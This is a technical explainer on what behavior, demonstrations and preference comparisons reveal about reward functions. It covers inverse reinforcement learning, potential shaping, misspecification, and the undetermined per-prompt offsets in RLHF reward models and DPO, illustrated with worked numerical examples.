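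$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(S')\mid s,a\big].$$

There can be at most one such reward, because taking the logarithm of the formula for the policy and solving for $r$ gives the expression above, with $V_{\text{soft}}$ in place of $v$.

It remains to show that this reward really does have $v$ as its value function. Substitute the reward into the equation for $V_{\text{soft}}$ and write $g(s)=(V_{\text{soft}}(s)-v(s))/\lambda$ for the discrepancy between the two. The equation becomes

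$$e^{g(s)}=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(S')\mid s,a]\big).$$

The right-hand side is an average, so it lies between $e^{\gamma g_{\min}}$ and $e^{\gamma g_{\max}}$, where $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest discrepancies. In the state with the smallest discrepancy, this gives $g_{\min}\ge\gamma g_{\min}$, and since $\gamma<1$, $g_{\min}$ cannot be negative. In the state with the largest discrepancy, $g_{\max}\le\gamma g_{\max}$, so $g_{\max}$ cannot be positive. The discrepancy is therefore zero everywhere, so the formula for the policy returns $\pi$.

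Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A reward $r(s,a)$ consists of $|S||A|$ numbers. The policy supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves $|S|$ numbers free, which are the values $v(s)$, one for each state. The two rooms have four unknown rewards and two observed frequencies, so two numbers remain free. The table gives three of the rewards that fit a frequency of 0.711 when $\lambda=1$.

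| Chosen $v(0)$, $v(1)$ | Stay in room 0 | Switch out of room 0 | Stay in room 1 | Switch out of room 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| 12.41, 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12.41, 3.41 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |

The middle row is the room reward, and the bottom row is the shaped reward with $\Phi(0)=0$ and $\Phi(1)=10$. More generally, replacing $v$ with $v-\Phi$ adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, so changing $v$ is equivalent to applying potential shaping. Noisy behavior determines the sizes of both losses in the two rooms, which narrows the cone of feasible rewards to a plane.

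The rewards in the top row of the table are log-probabilities, so they contain no information beyond the policy. Cao and colleagues explain that the reward is hard to identify because an agent's choices combine the immediate reward with the value it places on future states. An agent may move to room 1 because it is rewarded for the move or because it will be rewarded once there. Observing the same agent with a second discount factor or in a suitably different environment can separate the immediate reward from the future value.

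### How general is this result?

Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy policies determine the reward up to the same changes, namely potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. (Redistribution doesn't appear in the theorem of Cao and colleagues because their rewards have the form $r(s,a)$.) For Boltzmann-rational behavior, the corresponding formula is

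$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)}+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(S')\mid s,a\big],$$

where $v$ is now the ordinary optimal value function. The logarithmic term is the advantage, which is zero for the most frequent action.

Noise also helps an observer who sees only trajectories. Unlike an optimal agent, a noisy agent that starts in room 1 leaves after three or four steps on average. Given enough time, it tries every action in every state it can reach. Skalse and colleagues show that the trajectories of either noisy agent therefore contain almost as much information as the full policy. The only additional ambiguity is that the reward can take any value on transitions the agent can never reach from its starting states.

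Entropy is not the only possible bonus for randomness. Suppose the bonus in each state is $\lambda\sum_a h(\pi(a\mid s))$ for some strictly concave function $h$. If the agent gives both $a$ and $a'$ positive probability, shifting a little probability from one to the other must not improve its total, so

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')=\lambda\big[h'(\pi(a'\mid s))-h'(\pi(a\mid s))\big],$$

where $Q$ includes future bonuses. An observer who knows $h$ can therefore still compute differences in $Q$ from the probabilities. This works for every pair of actions if the bonus is steep, which means that $h'(p)$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A steep bonus makes it worthwhile to give every action at least a small probability, and entropy has this property.

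A quadratic bonus, $h(p)=-p^2/2$, is not steep. With $\lambda=1$, an agent in the two rooms takes the correct action with probability 0.95 under the room reward, but with probability 1 under both the move reward and the doubled room reward. When a mistake loses the agent 1 or more, the agent never makes it, and the observer learns only that the loss is at least 1.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result for entropy to much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as a car's position and steering wheel angle. The extended result covers problems with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards that may change from step to step. In these problems, two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by shaping, with a separate potential for each step, and by changes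 to the reward on a set of state-action pairs that the agent has zero probability of encountering. Continuous spaces always allow the second kind of difference. For example, the probability of steering at exactly 10 degrees is zero, so no amount of data can determine the reward for that angle.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also examine how quickly an observer can learn the identifiable part of the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and estimate the weights from $n$ demonstrated trajectories. The squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ in directions where changing the weights affects behavior. Other changes, such as raising the weight of a feature that equals 1 on every step, don't affect behavior, so more data don't help to detect them.

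If the reward does not change over time, watching an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose the agent in the two rooms acts only twice and knows this. Its last choice depends only on immediate rewards, so an agent with the room reward chooses at random, while one with the shaped reward almost always leaves room 0 to collect 9. The first choice then reveals the difference in value between the rooms. Cao and colleagues prove that such data determine the reward up to a constant under suitable conditions on the environment, which the two rooms satisfy.

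### Agents whose preferences change over time

All of these results assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed factor for each step of delay. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$, seems to describe people better. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behavior of such agents does not, in general, provide enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

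The difficulty arises because people can change their minds. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a person first chooses between going home and buying a gym membership, which gives a reward of $-1$. A member can then go home or exercise, which gives $-16$ immediately and $30$ one step later. Going home gives $0$ and ends the episode. With $k=1$, buying and exercising is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$ at the outset, so it is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home is better. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals for every possible sequence of rewards.

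A second reward for the same gym shows how this can hide the best plan. Suppose buying gives a reward of 1, exercising gives −1, and the later benefit is 0. The person chooses with Boltzmann noise at $\beta=1$ and is naive, so they expect to carry out whichever plan looks best at the moment. Under either reward, buying looks better than going home by 1, so they buy with probability 0.731. Once they have bought, exercising looks worse than going home by 1, so they exercise with probability 0.269. Yet the best plan, judged from the outset, is to buy and exercise under the original reward and to buy and go home under the second.

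With exponential discounting, the comparison between exercising and going home would have the same sign at the start as later, so the later choices would also reveal which plan was better at the start. With hyperbolic discounting, the observer sees only the later comparison, but the best plan depends on the earlier one and on which of the two preferences one takes to be the person's real one.

### Does the assumed noise do the identifying?

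One could object that the cardinal information comes from the observer's model rather than from the data. Consider a clumsy agent that presses the wrong button 28.9% of the time, whatever the stakes. In the two rooms, it behaves exactly like the Boltzmann-rational agent with the room reward. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise will conclude that a mistake reduces reward by 0.9 in either room, even if the true reduction is a hundred times larger in one room than in the other.

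The objection is correct, and the theorem of Cao and colleagues strengthens it. If the reward may depend on both the state and the action, every policy that gives all actions positive probability fits some reward perfectly, so data from a single environment can never contradict the assumed noise. If the reward may depend only on the state, the model makes a testable prediction that the agent will make mistakes equally often in the two rooms.

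We cannot always learn both the reward and the model of the agent from the same behavior. For example, an agent that wants to be in room 1 and usually chooses well behaves just like one that wants to be in room 0 and usually chooses badly. Skalse and Abate's survey reports that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved several impossibility results for learning both together, and that a preference for simple explanations still admits degenerate solutions. It also cites an experimental study by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of human behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. The cardinal information is useful, but it can be no more reliable than the model of the agent's mistakes.

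### Which modeling errors are harmless?

A learner with a wrong model of behavior can still draw a correct conclusion about the reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate consider a learner that assumes that a model $f$ maps rewards to behavior, when the true model is $g$. The learner observes the behavior $g(R^*)$ produced by the true reward $R^*$, and infers some reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H)=g(R^*)$. The error is harmless if $R_H$ is always equivalent to $R^*$, where the intended use of the reward determines which rewards count as equivalent.

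They prove that, provided $f$ would be good enough if it were correct, an error is harmless exactly when $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some transformation $t$ that turns every reward into an equivalent one. The real agent must therefore behave like an agent of the assumed kind with an equivalent reward. A wrong $\beta$ meets this condition. For example, if the agent has $\beta=2$ and the learner assumes $\beta=1$, the learner infers the doubled room reward, which ranks all policies correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) confirms that any error in $\beta$ or in the weight $\lambda$ of the entropy bonus is harmless in this sense.

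A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise can be wrong about much more and still succeed if the user only wants an optimal policy for the same environment. By the condition above, the learner will find the optimal policies as long as the agent's most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. The clumsy agent meets this condition, but the maximum-causal-entropy agent at the two doors does not. That agent usually takes the right-hand door, so the learner infers that this door is better, although the best payment is behind the left-hand one. Confusing the two standard models of noise can therefore lead to the wrong policy even with unlimited data.

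Errors about the discount factor are more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that if potential shaping doesn't change the behavior a model predicts, no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe, except in trivial environments. Both standard models of noise have this property. The result holds because shaping leaves the predicted behavior unchanged only if it uses the agent's discount factor, and the potential can be arbitrarily large.

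Suppose the agent in the two rooms has the room reward and a discount factor of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. The learner may choose any $v$ in the formula of Cao and colleagues, for example $v(0)=200$ and $v(1)=0$. With $\lambda=1$, the inferred reward is 20.76 for staying in room 0, 199.66 for switching out of it, −0.34 for staying in room 1 and −179.24 for switching out of it. With a discount factor of 0.89, this reward explains the observed behavior perfectly. With the correct factor of 0.9, staying in room 0 forever returns about 208, while moving to room 1 for good returns about 197. A planner that used the inferred reward with the correct discount factor would therefore go to room 0 and stay there. The error of 0.01 in the discount factor adds an extra reward of 0.01 times $v$ of the next state, which is 2 for each step that ends in room 0. This outweighs the 0.9 that the agent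 loses by choosing room 0 over room 1.

A wrong transition law has a similar effect. Suppose the door of room 0 jams 1% of the time, but the learner uses a transition law in which it always opens. The shaping terms again fail to cancel, and if the potential is large enough, the remainder makes up most of the reward.

These are worst cases, because an error counts as harmless only if the guarantee holds for every learner that fits the data. A learner that chose $v=0$ would infer the log-probabilities as the reward, which lead to the right room with either discount factor. A learner that considered only state rewards would estimate the difference between the rooms as 1.011 instead of 1. The damage from a small error in the discount factor depends on how the learner chooses among the rewards that fit, and noisy behavior provides no basis for that choice.

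## What do comparisons of trajectories reveal that demonstrations do not?

Noisy behavior leaves one number per state in the reward function undetermined because an agent only chooses between plans that start in the same state. A person can judge which of two trajectories is better even if they start in different states, last for different lengths of time, or include mistakes that a competent agent would rarely make.

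### Full trajectories and fragments

A full trajectory begins in one of the environment's starting states and never ends. A fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory, which can begin in any state and may even contain no steps at all. Skalse and colleagues assume that the evaluator, the person who makes the comparison, judges both by their return $G$. A noiseless evaluator always prefers the higher return. A noisy evaluator prefers $\zeta_2$ to $\zeta_1$ with probability

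$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[G(\zeta_2)-G(\zeta_1)]}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in return, here multiplied by $\beta$.

Suppose an evaluator with $\beta=1$ compares one step of staying in room 1 with one step of staying in room 0. Under the room reward, the returns are 1 and 0, so the evaluator prefers room 1 with probability 0.73. Under the shaped reward with $\Phi(0)=0$ and $\Phi(1)=10$, both steps earn 0 and the probability is 0.5. No demonstration in this building can distinguish these two rewards, but about 20 answers to this question would usually be enough.

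Comparisons can also detect successor-state redistribution. In the earlier jamming-door example, demonstrations cannot distinguish a reward of 1 for every attempt to switch from a reward of 2 for a successful attempt and 0 for a jammed one. An evaluator comparing a successful attempt with a jammed one sees the outcomes as well as the actions. The evaluator is indifferent under the first reward and prefers the successful attempt with probability 0.88 under the second.

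An empty fragment has a return of zero, so if the evaluator prefers a single step to an empty fragment with probability $p$, the reward for that step is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A learner that knows $\beta$ can recover the whole reward function by repeating this comparison for each possible transition. However, this is an odd question to ask a person, and a learner that only compares clips of equal length cannot make this comparison. Adding a constant to the reward for every step then raises both returns by the same amount, so the answers cannot reveal the constant.

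### What each kind of comparison leaves undetermined

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for six data sources. A lottery is a probability distribution over full trajectories, and the evaluator judges each lottery by its expected return. The last column covers only the doubled, move and shaped rewards, and assumes that the agent always starts in room 0.

| Data source | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect | Indistinguishable from the room reward |
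| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state | Shaped |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, known $\beta$ | None | None of the three |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories, known $\beta$ | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state | Shaped |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling; at most any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero | Doubled |
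| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least positive scaling, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state | Doubled, move, shaped |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries | Positive scaling, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state | Doubled, move, shaped |

No source provides information about transitions it never covers. Fragments leave out only the impossible transitions, while full trajectories leave out all transitions that the agent cannot reach from a starting state.

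Shaping changes the return of a full trajectory by $-\Phi(s_0)$, so a potential that is the same in every starting state changes all returns equally and affects no comparison. If the agent always starts in room 0, the potential of room 1 can therefore be anything, and comparing full trajectories reveals no more about the shaped reward than watching a noisy agent does. If the agent may also start in room 1, the evaluator can compare staying there forever with staying in room 0 forever. The returns are 10 and 0 under the room reward, but both are 0 under the shaped reward. Comparisons then determine the reward up to a constant added to every step.

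Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse, that shaping is the only change to reachable rewards that shifts all these returns equally. Suppose two rewards give returns $G$ and $G'$ that differ by a constant $k$ on every full trajectory. Take any opening $\zeta$ that leads to state $s$ in $n$ steps, and follow it with any continuation $\xi$. Since the return of the whole is $G(\zeta)+\gamma^nG(\xi)$,

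$$G(\xi)-G'(\xi)=\frac{k-G(\zeta)+G'(\zeta)}{\gamma^n}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $\xi$, so the difference is the same for every continuation from $s$. If we call this difference $\Phi(s)$ and compare the returns before and after a single step, we get the shaping formula.

The extra precision from noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments has no practical value for an agent that will act in the same environment with the same discount factor, because shaping and scaling the reward do not change the optimal policy. The extra precision matters if the discount factor changes or the process stops early, since shaping can then change which behavior is best.

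### Order without size

Like optimal behavior, noiseless comparisons reveal an order but not the size of any difference. In the two-room example, they leave only the scale of the reward undetermined. Under the room reward, both actions in room 0 tie with an empty fragment and the two actions in room 1 tie with each other, so the only undetermined value is the reward for a step in room 1.

A ranking of trajectories leaves out how much better one is than another, and in environments with chance, this missing information can change the best decision. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 3 under one reward, and 0, 2 and 3 under another. An evaluator ranks them identically under both. Suppose the agent can choose either the middle trajectory or a fair coin flip between the other two. The flip is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should flip under the first reward and take the middle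 trajectory under the second. Without chance, the ranking is enough to find the best plan, because each plan from a given starting state leads to exactly one trajectory and the best plan is the one whose trajectory ranks highest.

Lotteries recover the missing information. The evaluator can say what probability of the best outcome would make a gamble between the best and worst outcomes as good as the middle one. If the worst and best returns are 0 and 3, the answer is 1/3 for a middle return of 1 and 2/3 for a middle return of 2. This method determines utilities up to scale and an additive constant, and economists have used it since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on expected utility in the 1940s.

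A system can face the same difficulty without any coin flips if it has to treat different situations alike. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat a language model as choosing among strategies it has already learned, without always recognizing which kind of query it faces. In an example adapted from theirs, the model cannot tell three equally common kinds of query apart. Strategy A scores 1 on the first two kinds and 0 on the third, strategy B scores 0 on the first two and 1 on the third, and strategy C scores 0.9 on all three. C has the best average, but if it scored 0.1 on all three, A would be best, even though the strategies' ranking on each kind of query would be unchanged. Standard training on preferences in effect adds up points for each strategy's rank on each kind of query, so it selects A in both cases.

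Zhao and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this problem. For any pretrained model and any method of training on noiseless preferences, there is a utility function for which the trained model falls short of the best attainable utility by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more of the same kind would not help. This is a worst case, and the shortfall on a particular task may be much smaller.

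### Asking for more than an order

Some researchers have responded by also asking people how strongly they prefer one option to another. Whitfill and Slocum (*Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, 2025) asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, for over 25,000 pairs of responses. The labelers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than choosing a winner. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices, so the amounts contain a learnable signal. It is less certain that they measure the strength of people's preferences, because the test used the same kind of label as the training data and nobody paid.

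A learner may not need to know the size of each preference if it knows which preferences are stronger. In the coin-flip example, flipping is better exactly when the gap between the best and middle outcomes exceeds the gap between the middle and worst ones. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers such rankings of preferences from response times, since people tend to answer faster when one option is clearly better. It compares times only within groups, such as answers from the same person, so that differences in reading speed do not distort the ranking. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry learning with 61–83% of the data. The response times in these tests were synthetic, and real ones may be noisier.

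Ratings can supply a fixed zero and a unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the reward of a response as normally distributed, and comparisons alone determine neither the level nor the scale of that reward. Judgments of whether each response exceeds two fixed thresholds supply the missing information. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgments place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1. The average reward must then be 1, and 0 lies one standard deviation below it, so the standard deviation is also 1. This works only if evaluators agree on what the thresholds mean.

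Asking people to choose the best of three options can reveal how rewards vary together. How often people prefer one item to another depends on both the average gap in reward between them and how much that gap varies, and pairwise data cannot fully separate the two. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices separate them when rewards follow a joint normal distribution.

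Evaluators may also have several goals that conflict, such as speed and safety. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let them answer that two trajectories are equally good or that they are incomparable. In their model, the answers depend only on the sum of the differences between the trajectories across goals and on how widely those differences spread. With enough variety in the comparisons, the sum is identifiable, but the separate goals are harder to recover. With two goals, the learner cannot determine which is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of goals fit the answers. For example, a trajectory that is better by 3 on one goal and equal on two others, which involves no conflict, produces the same answers as one that is better by 2 on two goals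 and worse by 1 on the third.

### When does a second source help?

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe each piece of feedback by its feasible set, the set of rewards consistent with it, and combine several pieces by intersecting their sets. The earlier reward assigns −2 to staying in room 1 and 4 to staying in room 0, yet it makes the agent move to room 1 and stay there. Optimal behavior cannot rule out this reward, but a single noiseless judgment that a step in room 1 is better than a step in room 0 does.

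According to Skalse and colleagues, two sources together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone whenever each can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other cannot. In the table, for example, noisy comparisons of full trajectories cannot detect the shaping, and noiseless comparisons of fragments cannot detect the doubling, but together they single out the room reward.

Given unlimited data and a known $\beta$, demonstrations from a noisy agent add no information to noisy comparisons of full trajectories, because any change to the reward function that doesn't affect the comparisons doesn't affect the demonstrations either. Many data sources from a single environment overlap in this way. Reward shaping cancels out whenever the data depend only on differences between returns from the same state. Comparisons of trajectory fragments avoid this cancellation because fragments can start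 and end anywhere.

Lazzati and Metelli propose that a learner with no further source of information choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. Suppose the learner knows that the extreme returns in the coin-flip example are 0 and 3, but only that the middle return lies between them. Always taking the middle trajectory could lose 1.5, and so could always flipping the coin. Choosing between the two with equal probability limits the expected loss to 0.75. This figure measures how much the missing information could matter for the decision.

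### What comparisons assume about the evaluator

The results for noisy comparisons assume that the learner knows each preference probability exactly, which requires many answers to the same question. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets usually contain only one answer per pair. Large differences in reward are especially hard to measure because evaluators so rarely choose the worse option. Going straight to room 1 from room 0 beats staying in room 0 forever by 9 under the room reward and by 18 under its double. With $\beta=1$, an evaluator would choose wrongly about once in 8,000 comparisons under the first and once in 66 million under the second. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice. Evaluators would reject an answer with either flaw almost every time, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the two flaws as equally important.

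The learner must also assume the right curve for turning differences in return into probabilities. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that a wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards. If an evaluator's errors follow a standard normal distribution, differences of 1 and 2 produce preference probabilities of 0.841 and 0.977. A learner that assumes a Bradley-Terry model with $\beta=1$ infers differences of 1.67 and 3.76 from these probabilities. Comparisons can expose this error, because under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to those for A over C. If A's return exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 1, the two inferred differences add up to 3.34, but the difference inferred from comparing A with C directly is 3.76. Kallus's method learns a policy without specifying the curve, and the method in *Sign-SZPO* (2025) uses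 only the direction of each preference.

Learning from comparisons also assumes that the evaluator judges by return. Leaving room 0 and staying there both earn 0 under the room reward, so the evaluator should be indifferent between them. A person might still prefer the step that ends in the better room. If the evaluator adds the discounted value of the final room, leaving is worth 9 and staying is worth 8.1, and the learner will wrongly conclude that leaving earns 0.9 more reward. An evaluator who sees only part of what happened can cause similar errors.

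*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) shows that when several evaluators have unknown reliability, the reward is identifiable only up to an additive constant and a multiplier. The multiplier may be negative because the learner cannot tell honest evaluators from ones who tend to report the opposite of what they prefer.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows each pair of options its own default, a tendency to pick one of them regardless of reward. Any reward function can then fit any set of preference probabilities. An evaluator who chooses room 1 over room 0 with probability 0.73 may value room 1 at 1 more than room 0, or at 5 less with a default of 6 in its favor. More answers of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations, so the learner needs an independent way to measure or limit the default.

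## What does preference training leave undetermined in a language model's reward model?

Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people which of two responses to a prompt is better, train a reward model to predict the answers, and train a language model to write responses that score highly. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, these comparisons resemble comparisons of full trajectories from a single starting state, which provide no information about the level of reward at that state.

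### One free number per prompt

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the observed choice. Now add a number $c(x)$, which may depend on the prompt but not on the response, to every score:

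$$[r(x,y_w)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_l)+c(x)]=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and accuracy depends only on the sign of that difference, so adding the same number to every response's score for a prompt changes neither. For example, if two responses score 2 and 1, the model predicts that people prefer the first with probability $\sigma(1)=0.73$. If both scores rise by 5, to 7 and 6, the probability is still 0.73. The added number can be different for each prompt, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 such numbers undetermined.

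### Why the trained policy is unaffected

Developers usually train the language model, which is the policy $\pi$, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It penalizes the policy for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. (Most papers call the weight of this penalty $\beta$. It plays the same role as the weight $\lambda$ of the entropy bonus.) The best policy is

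$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\lambda}$, so the factor cancels. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the reference model gives the better response with probability 0.2 and the worse one with probability 0.8. The best policy gives the better response with probability 0.40 and the worse one with probability 0.60, whether they score 2 and 1 or 7 and 6. Even if the network cannot represent this policy exactly, the constant does not affect which of the policies it can represent is best, because it changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount.

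The prompt-dependent term $c(x)$ can still slow learning. A simple training algorithm samples responses and makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward. If two responses to a prompt score 7 and 6, the algorithm makes both more likely, and the effect of the one-point difference emerges only after many samples. GRPO, a common algorithm, avoids this by sampling several responses to each prompt and subtracting their average reward from each one's reward, which removes $c(x)$.

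### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this ambiguity into a training method, known as DPO. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Any member of the class will therefore do. Solving the formula for the best policy gives

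$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. The remaining terms involve only the policy and the reference model, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The first term is the policy's implicit reward, the only member of the class for which $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}=1$. In the example, $\log Z$ is 1.30 for scores of 2 and 1, and 6.30 for scores of 7 and 6, so subtracting it gives implicit rewards of 0.70 and −0.30 in both cases. This normalization gives every prompt the same average of $e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$ under the reference model, whether that model answers the prompt well or badly. Implicit rewards are therefore a poor guide to which prompts have good responses.

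A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, with no discounting. Two reward functions are then equivalent if they differ by potential shaping, which adds $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward for each token. If every finished response has zero potential, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(x)$ over a full response, which is again the per-prompt constant. But the potential of every unfinished text can also take any value. A response with a total reward of 2 could receive all of it at the last token, or 5 at the first token and −3 later, as long as all responses with the same opening get the same adjustment.

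The implicit reward of a single token, $\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$, is the same for every reward in this larger class. Comparisons of whole responses can therefore determine how much each token helps or hurts relative to the best continuation, but not the token's own reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The implicit rewards of a model trained on whole summaries identified the incorrect tokens. This qualitative example does not establish how reliably the method finds errors.

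### When the policy cannot represent every reward

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest implicit reward that the network can represent, and that which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

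In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$. The response probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so the policy can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO sets $\theta$ to match the difference between their rewards. With $\lambda=2$, this gives $\theta=0.5$. The probability of the best response falls from 0.33 to 0.19, and the average reward from 2 to 1.88, even though the comparisons reflect the true rewards and the data are unlimited. Training the same policy against an accurate reward model would make $\theta$ negative and raise the average reward. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the DPO loss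 so that the fitted reward need not be one the policy can represent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a different objection, arguing that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. The earlier example violates this condition, since the better response has a probability of only 0.40. However, the derivation of DPO does not need the condition. With exact preference probabilities and an unrestricted policy, the DPO loss is also lowest at 0.40 and 0.60. The example seems to show that, in both methods, a strong penalty can preserve the reference model's bias toward worse responses. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradients weaken before the policy favors the preferred response, which is a problem of optimization and not of identifiability.

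### Comparing scores across prompts

Besides training policies, developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the highest-scoring responses in a large collection. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 2 and 1, and those to another score 4 and 3. A filter that keeps the top half selects both responses to the second prompt. If the first prompt's scores become 7 and 6, it selects both of that prompt's responses instead.

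| Change to the scores | Bradley-Terry loss | Policy trained with a KL penalty | Best response to each prompt | Top 30% across prompts | Responses above a fixed threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding one constant everywhere | Same | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Adding $c(x)$ | Same | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Doubling | Can change | Can change | Same | Same | Can change |

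In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much the prompt-level part of the scores matters for this kind of selection. They took 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. The average rating was 2.83 for a random selection and between 3.20 and 3.33 for selections by six reward models. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change the ranking within each prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33. GRPO uses a similar subtraction, which is harmless when training a policy but can be harmful when selecting data.

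The raw scores thus contained useful information about which prompts had good responses. Three of the six models were trained on ratings of individual responses, which constrain the level of the scores. The other three were trained only on pairwise comparisons, yet the subtraction hurt them at least as much on average.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons determine only the weights that affect differences between responses. Correctness varies between responses to the same prompt, so the data determine its weight, and a prompt with mostly correct responses will tend to get high scores. Whether the prompt is about mathematics is the same for every response, so the data leave that feature's weight undetermined, and its value depends on how training started and on any built-in preference for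 small weights. A score can therefore combine information about quality with an arbitrary offset for the topic.

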